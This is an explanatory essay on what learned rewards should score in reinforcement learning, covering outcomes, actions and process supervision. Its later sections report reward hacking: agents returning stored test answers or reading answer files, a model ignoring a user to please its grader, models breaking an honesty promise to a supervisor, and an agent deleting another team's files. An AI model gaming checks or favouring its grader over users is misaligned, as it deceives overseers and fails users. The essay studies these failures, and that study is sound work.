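# Should Learned Rewards Judge Outcomes, Actions, or the Process Connecting Them?

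## What a reward function can judge

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores higher. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. A programmer can write one for a board game in a single line that gives a point for each win. Nobody can do this for a helpful answer or a well-kept house, so developers instead fit a function to data, usually human judgments of behaviour, and use it to train the system. This fitted function is called a learned reward, or reward model.

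People disagree about what a learned reward should judge. Some would score only outcomes, such as whether a proof passes a checker or a room ends up tidy. Others would have an overseer score each action by the consequences the overseer expects. A third group would score the whole course of action, including how the system reached its result. A hand-written reward can be converted mathematically from one of these forms to another fairly easily, but the conversions are much less reliable when the reward is learned from data.

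### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define an MDP by six parts: a set of states the system can be in, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate. A transition is one step from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a next state $s'$, and a trajectory is a whole sequence of steps. The system chooses actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in each state.

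A state is Markov if it and the current action contain everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees only its current camera image. The robot can record identical images while moving at different velocities, so the same action can lead to different places, and the image alone is not a Markov state. Adding a velocity estimate or a few recent images to the state can fix this. Whether a problem counts as Markov therefore depends partly on how the designer describes it.

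The system's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards shrunk by powers of the discount rate $\gamma$:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Only the first reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, while distant rewards count almost as much as near ones when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The best policy has the highest average return, and a state's value is the average return from that state onwards.

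Suppose a robot at S has to deliver a cup, with a discount factor of 0.9. The short route takes one step but knocks over a vase. The long route goes through a hall, H, and takes two steps. Delivery gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The short route returns 10 and the long one returns $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase, because the reward depends only on delivering the cup.

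### Four things to score

Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 5 for a broken vase. The designer still has to decide what the penalty applies to. The set of things a reward function takes as input is its domain, and four domains matter here.

- A state reward, $R(s)$, scores the situation the robot arrives in. The charge falls on any state where the vase lies broken.
- A state-action reward, $R(s,a)$, scores what the robot does and where it does it. The charge falls on choosing "short" at S.
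- A transition reward, $R(s,a,s')$, scores a single step, including where it ended. The charge falls on the step that takes the vase from whole to broken.
- A trajectory reward scores the complete sequence, and its score need not be a sum of scores for the steps. It could pay for a delivery only if the robot went through the hall on the way, something the robot's position at the end does not reveal.

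State and transition rewards are easy to confuse. If a cat broke the vase an hour ago, a state reward penalizes the robot for every step it spends in a house with a broken vase, while a transition reward doesn't penalize it at all.

In the original problem, the state penalty and the action penalty work equally well. Each lowers the short route to $10 - 5 = 5$ and leaves the long route at 9, so the robot takes the long route through the hall. Someone then removes the vase without changing the reward.

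| Reward | Short route, vase present | Long route | Short route, vase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Charge of 5 on the state "vase broken" | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Charge of 5 on the action "short" | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Under the state reward, the short route is worth 10 again, so the robot goes back to using it. The action charge still makes the robot walk through the hall, even though there is no longer a vase to protect.

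The two rewards agree in the house where the designer wrote them, but they reflect different guesses about why the short route was bad. If the real objection was that the route crosses somebody's study, the action penalty is the right one and should still apply after the vase is removed. The example therefore doesn't show that state rewards are better in general.

### How one domain stands in for another

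Inside one fixed environment, a designer can replace any transition reward by a state-action reward. The recipe is to average over the possible next states, weighting each by its probability:

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')$$

Every policy has the same expected return under $\bar R$ as under $R$. The expected reward at any time step is an average over the states and actions the policy reaches and, for each state and action, over the next states. Averaging over the next states first, as $\bar R$ does, doesn't change the total. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the reward function as the mean reward under the dynamics. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the average is enough for making decisions because a system can influence its environment only through its actions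 and can't otherwise control which next state occurs.

If the short route breaks the vase with probability $p$ instead of always, a run along it scores 5 or 10, with an average of $10 - 5p$. The long route scores 9, so the short route is better only when $p$ is below 0.2. At $p = 0.5$ the short route averages 7.5, and the long route is better. If moving the vase back from the edge of its table then lowers $p$ to 0.1, the transition reward averages 9.5 and favours the short route. A designer who had stored the 7.5 and discarded the transition reward would still send the robot the long way, through the hall. The penalty of 5 on "short" was the same kind of stored average, computed for $p = 1$ and left in place when $p$ became 0.

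Averaging also blurs single runs. At $p = 0.5$ the lucky run and the unlucky one both score 7.5, which makes no difference to the best policy but would make a difference to anyone comparing the two runs. (Shifting reward among next states while keeping the average fixed is what Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution.)

The reverse problem gives further evidence that a designer can swap reward domains freely only within a single environment. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) studies how much an observer could learn about the dynamics by setting different rewards and noting which actions become optimal. Transition rewards distinguish more models of the dynamics than state-action rewards do, and state rewards distinguish the fewest.

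Adding memory to the state allows the reverse conversion, from transition rewards to state rewards. If each new state records the previous state, the last action and the current state, any transition reward is a function of the new state alone. For the robot, one extra bit recording whether it arrived by the short route turns the action penalty into a state reward. A state that stores the full history can also support a trajectory reward, which helps with tasks that no Markov reward on the original states can express. The drawback is that the number of states grows. A building with 100 positions and 4 actions has 100 ordinary states but up to 40,000 enlarged ones, and the number of possible full histories multiplies with every step. In theory this growth hardly matters, and Skalse and colleagues describe the choice of domain, when someone is modelling a task, as "usually a formality".

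### When the reward comes from data

They withdraw that reassurance for learned rewards. Three kinds of data matter most for understanding why.

The oldest way to learn a reward is from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of an expert's behaviour and searches for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses a state-action reward and points out that many rewards generally fit the same expert. A constant reward always fits because it makes every policy optimal, but it contains no information about the task.

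Comparisons are the second kind. A judge sees two trajectories, or two answers to one question, and picks the better. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each item a hidden score and ties the probability of preferring the first to the difference between the scores:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A judge who scored the robot's long route at 9 and the other at 5 would prefer the long one about 98 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no preference.

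The third kind is labels. A label can apply to the end result ("the final answer is correct") or to each step of the reasoning, which is typically marked correct, neutral or incorrect. Training on end results is called outcome supervision, and training on labelled steps is called process supervision. Step labels may come from people or from another program, and their usefulness depends on which.

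All three kinds of data record some features of what happened and omit others. A designer who models a task can add memory to the state, but one who learns from data has only the memory that was recorded. Skalse and colleagues observe that a designer who fits a state reward despite memory missing from the record implicitly assumes that the true reward does not depend on what is missing.

Suppose the robot's data list only positions (S, the hall, the delivery point) and omit the vase, while the judges, who did see it, rate the short route at 5 and the long one at 9. The short route visits only the delivery point, so a state reward on positions must give the delivery point 5. The long route then needs $R(\text{H}) + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, which gives the hall 4.5. This reward fits the data perfectly, but a robot that can stand still will stay in the hall forever, collecting 4.5 per step for a total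 of $4.5 / (1 - 0.9) = 45$, and never deliver the cup. The judges rated the long route higher because it spared the vase, but the hall is the only recorded difference between the routes, so the hall gets the reward. Had the data noted whether the vase was whole, a state reward of 10 for a clean delivery, 5 for a delivery with breakage and nothing for the hall would have fitted just as well.

Studies of learning from demonstrations differ in what they let the reward depend on. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that Ng and Russell's founding paper of 2000 let the reward depend only on the state, and that Cao and colleagues in 2021 let it depend on the state and action. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the full transition, which also includes the next state, and find structure that can't be seen when the reward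 depends on less.

Another response is to infer the missing memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) models this memory as a small automaton, a "reward machine", whose internal node changes as the system passes through certain states. The method must infer which states trigger a change, how the nodes connect and what reward each one carries. It relies partly on pairs of trajectories that must end at different nodes. This can recover memory that depends on the visited states, but it could not recover whether the vase was broken if the recorded states were the same either way.

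The text that a reward model scores also omits some of what influenced the judges. Lambert mentions that some people's preferences shift as they label one example after another, while the model treats each label as independent. The layout of the options on the screen can sway a choice too.

### Text as the state

It seems that the choice of domain should matter least for language models. They produce text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an MDP in which the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token appended. The state and action fully determine the next state, so averaging over next states is trivial. The next state also contains the previous state and the action, since its last token is the action and everything before it is the previous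 state. Each state therefore includes its own history without added memory.

The four domains therefore nearly coincide, and researchers switch between them with little comment, so the same number appears in three notations. *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes the reward as a function of a transition, though its value depends only on the final state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) writes it as a state-action reward that is zero everywhere except at the action that ends the response. Lambert describes the usual practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's comparisons scores a prompt and a whole response together, as if the response were a single action.

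The standard method fits the reward as though each response were a single action, but then trains the language model token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction. Before the last token, the only reward is a term that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. The reward for quality comes only at the end, so the training algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to it.

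The near-coincidence of actions and outcomes also depends on there being nothing to affect beyond the text, which isn't true for an agent. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two settings. Preference training on single responses is an MDP with one step, which ends once the model has responded to the prompt. An agent that searches the web or edits files faces a partially observable process, in which the model receives only an observation of the world's state. Some of its actions only produce text, while others change things outside the text.

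Suppose such an agent has to free disk space and deletes a folder. The transcript shows the command and a message that it succeeded, but not what the folder held, just as the earlier record left out the vase. The transcript would be the same, token for token, whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of somebody's thesis, so a reward computed only from the transcript must be the same in both cases. A reward based on the state of the world would differ between them, but it needs a judge who can inspect the disk or a backup of it.

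A reward function may also lack part of the history. *Agent-R1* (2025) notes that an agent's trajectory is no longer naturally one growing response. It treats each round of interaction (an observation, an action by the model, and an update of the environment) as a separate transition, with memory rules that vary by task. If those rules drop an early observation from the context, a reward computed only from the current context cannot depend on that observation.

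None of this determines what a reward should score. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), agents that call tools and write code receive a single reward at the end, for completing the task. The general form in Zhang and colleagues also allows rewards along the way.

### Three separate choices

Arguments over "outcome" and "process" often conflate three decisions that a designer can make independently. The first is the reward domain, meaning what the reward function takes as input. The second is whether the judge scores in hindsight, after seeing the results, or in foresight, without having seen them. The third is how far into the future rewards count toward an action's credit during training, which the discount rate and episode length control.

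The robot's behavior depends on the discount rate. If the penalty for breaking the vase stays at 5 but the discount rate is 0, only the first step counts. The short route still earns 5 on that step and the long route earns nothing for entering the hall, so the robot breaks the vase, even though the same reward function protected it before. The robot takes the long route only if $10\gamma$ exceeds 5, that is, if the discount rate is above 0.5.

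An overseer who knows the house could make up for this by scoring the two actions at S according to where each is likely to lead, giving 9 to "long" and 5 to "short". A robot that looks only one step ahead would then choose correctly. Because the overseer, rather than the training algorithm, is looking ahead, the result depends on how well the overseer predicts.

An overseer can also score actions in hindsight. The overseer could wait until the run is over, inspect the floor, and only then lower the score for the action "short". This score is attached to the action but reflects the outcome. In the earlier comparison, the penalty on the action remained after the vase was removed because one judgment had been made into a fixed function of the action. An overseer who judged each new run in hindsight would stop penalizing the action once there was nothing to break, and so would one who judged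 in foresight and knew the vase was gone.

People confuse reward models for reasoning in a similar way. In the common version that Lambert describes, an outcome reward model is trained by copying the verdict on the final answer onto every token. It then scores each token, which can look like a judgment of the process even though no one has judged the steps. A process reward model does learn from labels on steps, but Lambert cautions that these labels tend to mark whether a step is correct, which need not mean that the reasoning is on the right path. Expanding a bracket without error is a correct step even when it leads nowhere. A value function also gives a number at each token, but that number predicts how much more reward the current model will collect from there, so it changes as the model does.

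Ordinary preference training for chatbots is a fourth combination. The rater reads the complete response before choosing, and the method passes the response's score back to all its tokens, usually with no discount. The rater therefore judges the whole trajectory of the text in hindsight, and each token gets full credit for what came after it. But if the response is advice about a medicine or a contract, the rater chooses before anybody has followed it. The rater can judge the advice's effects on the world only in foresight, and the return doesn't include what happens to the person who takes it.

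## The case for judging outcomes

An early argument for rewarding outcomes is that the reward an expert pursues describes a task better than the policy the expert follows. Ng and Russell made this argument in their founding paper on inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) summarizes the idea by calling the reward "the most succinct and transferable description of a task".

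A reward that judges outcomes specifies the goal and leaves the agent to work out how to reach it. In the board game Go, the rule for who has won takes a few lines, while a complete policy would have to give a move for each of roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions. The rule also still applies on a smaller board, where that list of moves is useless.

This argument favours rewards over policies, and a penalty on an action is also a reward. It supports outcome rewards in particular because they don't depend on how a result is achieved. Once the vase was gone, the delivery robot's penalty for taking the short route had to change, but its penalty for breaking the vase did not. The argument also assumes that the designer has the true reward, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward fitted to demonstrations can perform very badly under new dynamics.

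### Recognizing a result without knowing the route

People can often recognize a good result without knowing how to reach it. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding the factor 89 by dividing 8,633 by each prime in order takes 24 divisions, and the gap widens quickly for longer numbers. Someone judging the outcome only has to do the multiplication, while someone judging the steps has to know which ones help reach the answer, which can be about as hard as solving the problem.

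Outcome training can therefore find methods that its designers would have rejected. The standard example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the side. AlphaGo's model of human play gave a probability of about one in 10,000 that a person would choose it. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

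AlphaGo had first learned to imitate records of human games, and had then played against itself with a reward only for winning. If expert players had scored its moves one by one during training, they would probably have marked this move down, and AlphaGo would have become less likely to play it. AlphaGo might have won the game without the move, so one win doesn't prove that the move was good. The match result is better evidence, because a program trained on wins and losses beat a player whose judgment of moves was about as good as any human's.

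Go suits outcome rewards unusually well, though. The rules define winning exactly, a program can score the final board with very little computation, and the moves have no side effects outside the game.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming share some of these advantages. A program can compare a final answer with a known one, or run code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes training a language model this way with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round of training works as follows.

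1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for instance 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group to get an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

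If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is about +2.65. This kind of training therefore reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones, which helps explain how it can amplify methods the model seldom tried before.

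DeepSeek applied this to a base model that had no prior training on worked examples of reasoning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its responses grew much longer, and it rechecked its steps more often, although nobody had labelled rechecking as good. In one transcript, an intermediate version stops partway through its algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts the derivation again. This is a weaker case than Move 37 because the base model was presumably trained on plenty of text in which people check their work, so the reward may only have made an existing behaviour more common.

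The reward also allowed ways of reasoning that the designers turned out to dislike. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Its reward covered only accuracy and format (the reasoning had to appear between two markers), so a correct answer scored the same whether or not the reasoning was readable.

GRPO also learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that if the model is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, that is under 1 per cent at $p = 0.5$ but about 92 per cent at $p = 0.01$, so the model learns little from the questions where it most needs help. When Agrawal and colleagues tested one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on DAPO-MATH, a hard set of problems, 82.9 per cent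 of the questions produced no reward. After one pass of training, the figure was still 78.2 per cent.

Even when the signal exists, it is crude because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned judges

DeepSeek tried to remedy this by scoring the steps with process reward models, but gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the company's decisions, lists the reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a model as the judge also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and the judge then needs retraining, which complicates the rest of training.

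Agrawal and colleagues report a similar problem. When they trained directly on combined step scores from a process reward model, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat. On the harder problem sets, the process reward model gave low scores to many correct solutions. Their method uses step scores only when every answer in a group has failed, and otherwise relies on the answer checker.

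DeepSeek's experience only partly supports rewarding outcomes rather than process. The difficulty of defining and judging a step is an argument against process rewards. But the worry about reward hacking applies to learned judges of both outcomes and processes, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that its developers avoided neural reward models for both. They relied instead on a fixed rule that a program could apply. Where no such rule exists, as with an essay or advice about a contract, rewarding outcomes still requires a learned judge.

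*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of training methods, describes the two stages of reinforcement learning used to train the final DeepSeek-R1. The first used rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks. The second covered all kinds of requests and added reward models trained on preferences.

The exact mix at other leading developers is less clear. Papers from 2026 don't give the proportions, but they suggest that checkable rewards play a large part. Agrawal and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a core driver of progress in reasoning models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) say that frontier labs are continuing to scale up reinforcement learning massively. They also studied a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's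 o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so OpenAI could separate the two kinds of training in at least that case.

### Optimizing the check

The main objection to outcome rewards is that the system optimizes the check, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Suppose a model has to write a sorting function, and the reward is 1 if the function passes some tests. Of its eight attempts, one sorts correctly, one returns stored answers for the test inputs, and six fail. The two passing attempts both get an advantage of +1.73, because the algorithm calculates advantages from the rewards alone.

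On a harder task, the honest attempts might all fail, and the attempt with stored answers would get +2.65. So the push towards cheating can be strongest on tasks the model can't yet do, which are also the tasks developers most want it to improve on.

NIST, the American standards agency, reports that as developers have turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as programming, they have begun to find the same problem, with models settling on unintended solutions that score well. Some transcripts from the o3 run show this plainly. In one that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a user asks for an odd number while a block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user's request to satisfy the grader.

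### How often frontier agents cheat

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for several other models.

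| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large (from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is unreliable, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too wide to be noise.

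The numbers are quite different in other tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved it, mostly by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of similar challenges had found 0.3 and 3.4 per cent. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate at which models cheated from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

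A cheating rate depends on the model, its tasks, its prompt and the method used to detect cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that reads the transcripts may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program, rather than a language model, can detect when an agent has used one. The rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Gray Swan's examples include an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted one that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it looks more like a careless side effect than an attempt to fool a scorer.

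These rates can't show whether outcome rewards cause the cheating, because the finished models differ in many ways besides their rewards. A low rate might come from better checks during training, separate safety training, or a model detecting that it is in a test. A high rate might partly reflect behavior learned from human text. The spread in rates is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, which is that any model trained heavily on outcomes ends up cheating a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly cheated on these tasks, although it comes from a company that uses reinforcement learning extensively.

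Højmark and colleagues come closer to a causal answer, because they compared earlier and later versions of one model within a single training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and another copy on documents saying that it rewards honesty. Then they gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the documents about finishing, and 9 per cent after training on those about honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

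In separate coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its response to other parties' preferences changed comparatively little. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader. It doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding outcomes, which would require a second training run on the same tasks with rewards based on judgments of steps instead.

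### Whether better checks solve the problem

Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that all this is a reason to build better checks. A programmer can hide the tests, add more of them, or look for stored answers. For formal proofs, the check nearly matches the goal, because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The remaining risk is mostly that someone wrote down the wrong statement to prove.

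The reply is correct but incomplete, because harder tasks need better checks. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2 per cent of attempts and tries to game the tests in another 10 per cent. A check that catches 90 per cent of the cheats lets through one cheat for every two honest solutions, and a check that catches 99 per cent lets through one for every twenty. If the model solves a harder task honestly only once in 10,000 attempts but tries to cheat just as often, the cheats that pass the 99 per cent check outnumber the honest solutions by ten to one. Developers who keep moving to harder tasks therefore have to keep improving their checks to stop cheats from making up a growing share of the solutions that pass.

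There is also some evidence that ending rewards for cheating has wider benefits. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferences as described in the documents, compared with 33 points for the original model. If rewarding cheating makes a model attend more to its grader in general, a check that withholds the reward should prevent some of that effect.

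Catching a cheat does less good when other agents can still see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The result is evidence against relying on rejection to control a deployed team of agents. It is weaker evidence about better checks in training, because these agents were reacting to what they read, whereas training makes a rejected answer less likely.

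Even a perfect check during training could not distinguish a model that does what its users want from one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both would do the task properly and get the same reward, so training would not favor the first. Højmark and colleagues expect the two to behave differently later, when no grader is present or the grader is easier to fool.

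## The case for judging each step in foresight

An outcome reward reinforces any behavior that passes the check, including behavior nobody would have approved beforehand. An overseer can instead score each proposed action before the model takes it, based on what the action seems likely to lead to. The eventual result doesn't change the score. A model that proposes storing the test answers instead of writing a sorting function loses reward if the overseer recognizes the plan, even if the stored answers would have passed the tests.

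### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, set out an early version of this idea. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

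Arthur chooses actions by predicting how highly Hugh would rate them, so in practice Hugh doesn't have to rate most of them. Arthur has no separate goal for the world. If the predicted profit were high enough, an agent that maximizes a company's profits would take an action its owner would forbid. Arthur would take that action only if it expected Hugh to rate it highly.

Arthur can still behave as though it plans far ahead. Christiano wants Hugh to rate one action above another whenever Hugh expects it to have better consequences. Suppose Arthur runs a laboratory, and an experiment in three weeks needs a chemical that takes two weeks to arrive. Ordering the chemical achieves nothing today, but Hugh rates the order highly because he foresees the need. Arthur places the order after comparing only today's ratings. The delivery robot with a discount rate of 0 likewise chose correctly once an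 overseer had scored its two routes.

In reinforcement learning terms, Hugh's rating stands in for an action value: the return to expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. An agent that always picks the highest true action value behaves optimally over the whole future. If every rating is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, each choice costs at most $2\varepsilon$, and the discounted total loss is at most

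$$2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon\gamma + 2\varepsilon\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the distant future matters to Hugh. Rating errors of up to 0.25 can add up to a loss of as much as 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and as much as 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Foresight can therefore replace a long-term goal, but small errors matter more as tasks get longer.

The ratings also have to reflect risk. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving an unnecessary detour 0.995, so that the detour has a higher expected rating than driving. He can also rate the choice by what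 Arthur knew, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe.

Christiano expects this design to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. Christiano seems right about careless ratings, but less so about ratings that are wrong in a predictable direction, since an agent searching for high approval may find exactly the actions Hugh misjudges. He acknowledges this and proposes that Arthur's internal decisions, such as which calculation to run next, should also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur never searches for Hugh's mistakes. He thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent this way without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

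### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit, makes a broader argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022). It places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, training adjusts the whole system to improve its final results, while at the process end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one.

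Ought uses MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or built-in rules, as its example of the outcome end of the spectrum. One of its networks encodes the position, another predicts how the position will change, and a third estimates the position's value and suggests moves. Training optimized all three together for reward and consistency with one another, so the second network's internal states need not match anything a player would recognize, even though the network looks like a model of the game.

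A literature review on whether to take iron supplements is an example from the process end. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study is a randomized trial on similar people with a low risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail and summarizes the rest. If none remain, it relaxes the question and searches again. Developers can train a separate model for each step on human examples or ratings of that step. A system between the process and outcome ends might follow these steps but learn its search queries from ratings of the final answers.

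The argument for judging the process starts with tasks whose results arrive too late to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to reward a forecast about a vaccine's long-term effects, and much of policy and AI safety research has the same problem. Results are plentiful for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a brief conversation. Training only on outcomes would therefore improve AI faster at persuasion than at policy advice. This is a strong reason to want another source of reward, but the overseers judging each step have seldom seen how thirty-year policies turn out either, so they have had little chance to correct their own foresight.

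Ought's next premise is that capable systems will game outcome measures. A measure can't fully separate what is good from what only seems good, and tampering with a sensor may be easier than doing the job. In 2022, Ought thought AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics. Gray Swan's cheating rates show that this is out of date, but the low rates of the best agents suggest that developers can keep the problem small on at least some tasks.

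Judging steps in foresight only works if people can tell whether a step is good without seeing its results. Ought points out that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood the plan and the modules, not because they had watched many similar telescopes do it. For AI, I expect people's ability to judge steps this way to be the first premise to fail. Engineers had tested the telescope's modules and knew the physics behind them, but nobody has checked the computation behind a language model's proposed step in the same way.

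Finally, Ought argues that early choices may be hard to reverse. A team can start with separate, understandable components and then tune them all together to raise one overall score. The components then lose their separate meanings, and restoring them would lower the score. Ought hopes that process-based systems could also resist being replaced, with one component rejecting any change that makes the others harder to understand, but concedes that this resistance looks weaker than that of outcome-based systems. A reader commenting on the essay asked why anyone maintaining the system would include such a component when under pressure to raise the overall score.

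Since then, leading developers have greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks whose answers a program can check. This is consistent with the lock-in premise, but also with the simpler explanation that outcome training worked better on those tasks.

### Rewarding a plan before anyone carries it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the idea more narrowly. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) considers what a fictional AI company could do if it were about to build very powerful systems. One option is to ask a model for a plan to reach some goal, instead of asking it to reach the goal itself. The company rewards the plan for making sense to its readers, regardless of how well the plan later works.

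Judging each step in foresight gives the model fewer things to manipulate. It can try to raise its reward by influencing the person reading the plan, but tampering with the wider world won't help. Karnofsky lists AI trained this way among several kinds of limited AI that might be good enough to improve cybersecurity, help with alignment research or check other systems. He doesn't present it as a complete solution.

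Steven Byrnes (2023) worked out the details in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* after a long exchange with Karnofsky. He describes the following procedure.

1. The model thinks in an isolated environment, with no internet access or human contact.
2. It proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small fraction of proposals, an auditor pauses the run and rates the proposal before anyone acts on it.
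4. Training uses that rating to adjust only what the model did since its previous step.
5. When there is no audit, a person or a simple script carries out the step, and the model starts thinking about the next one.

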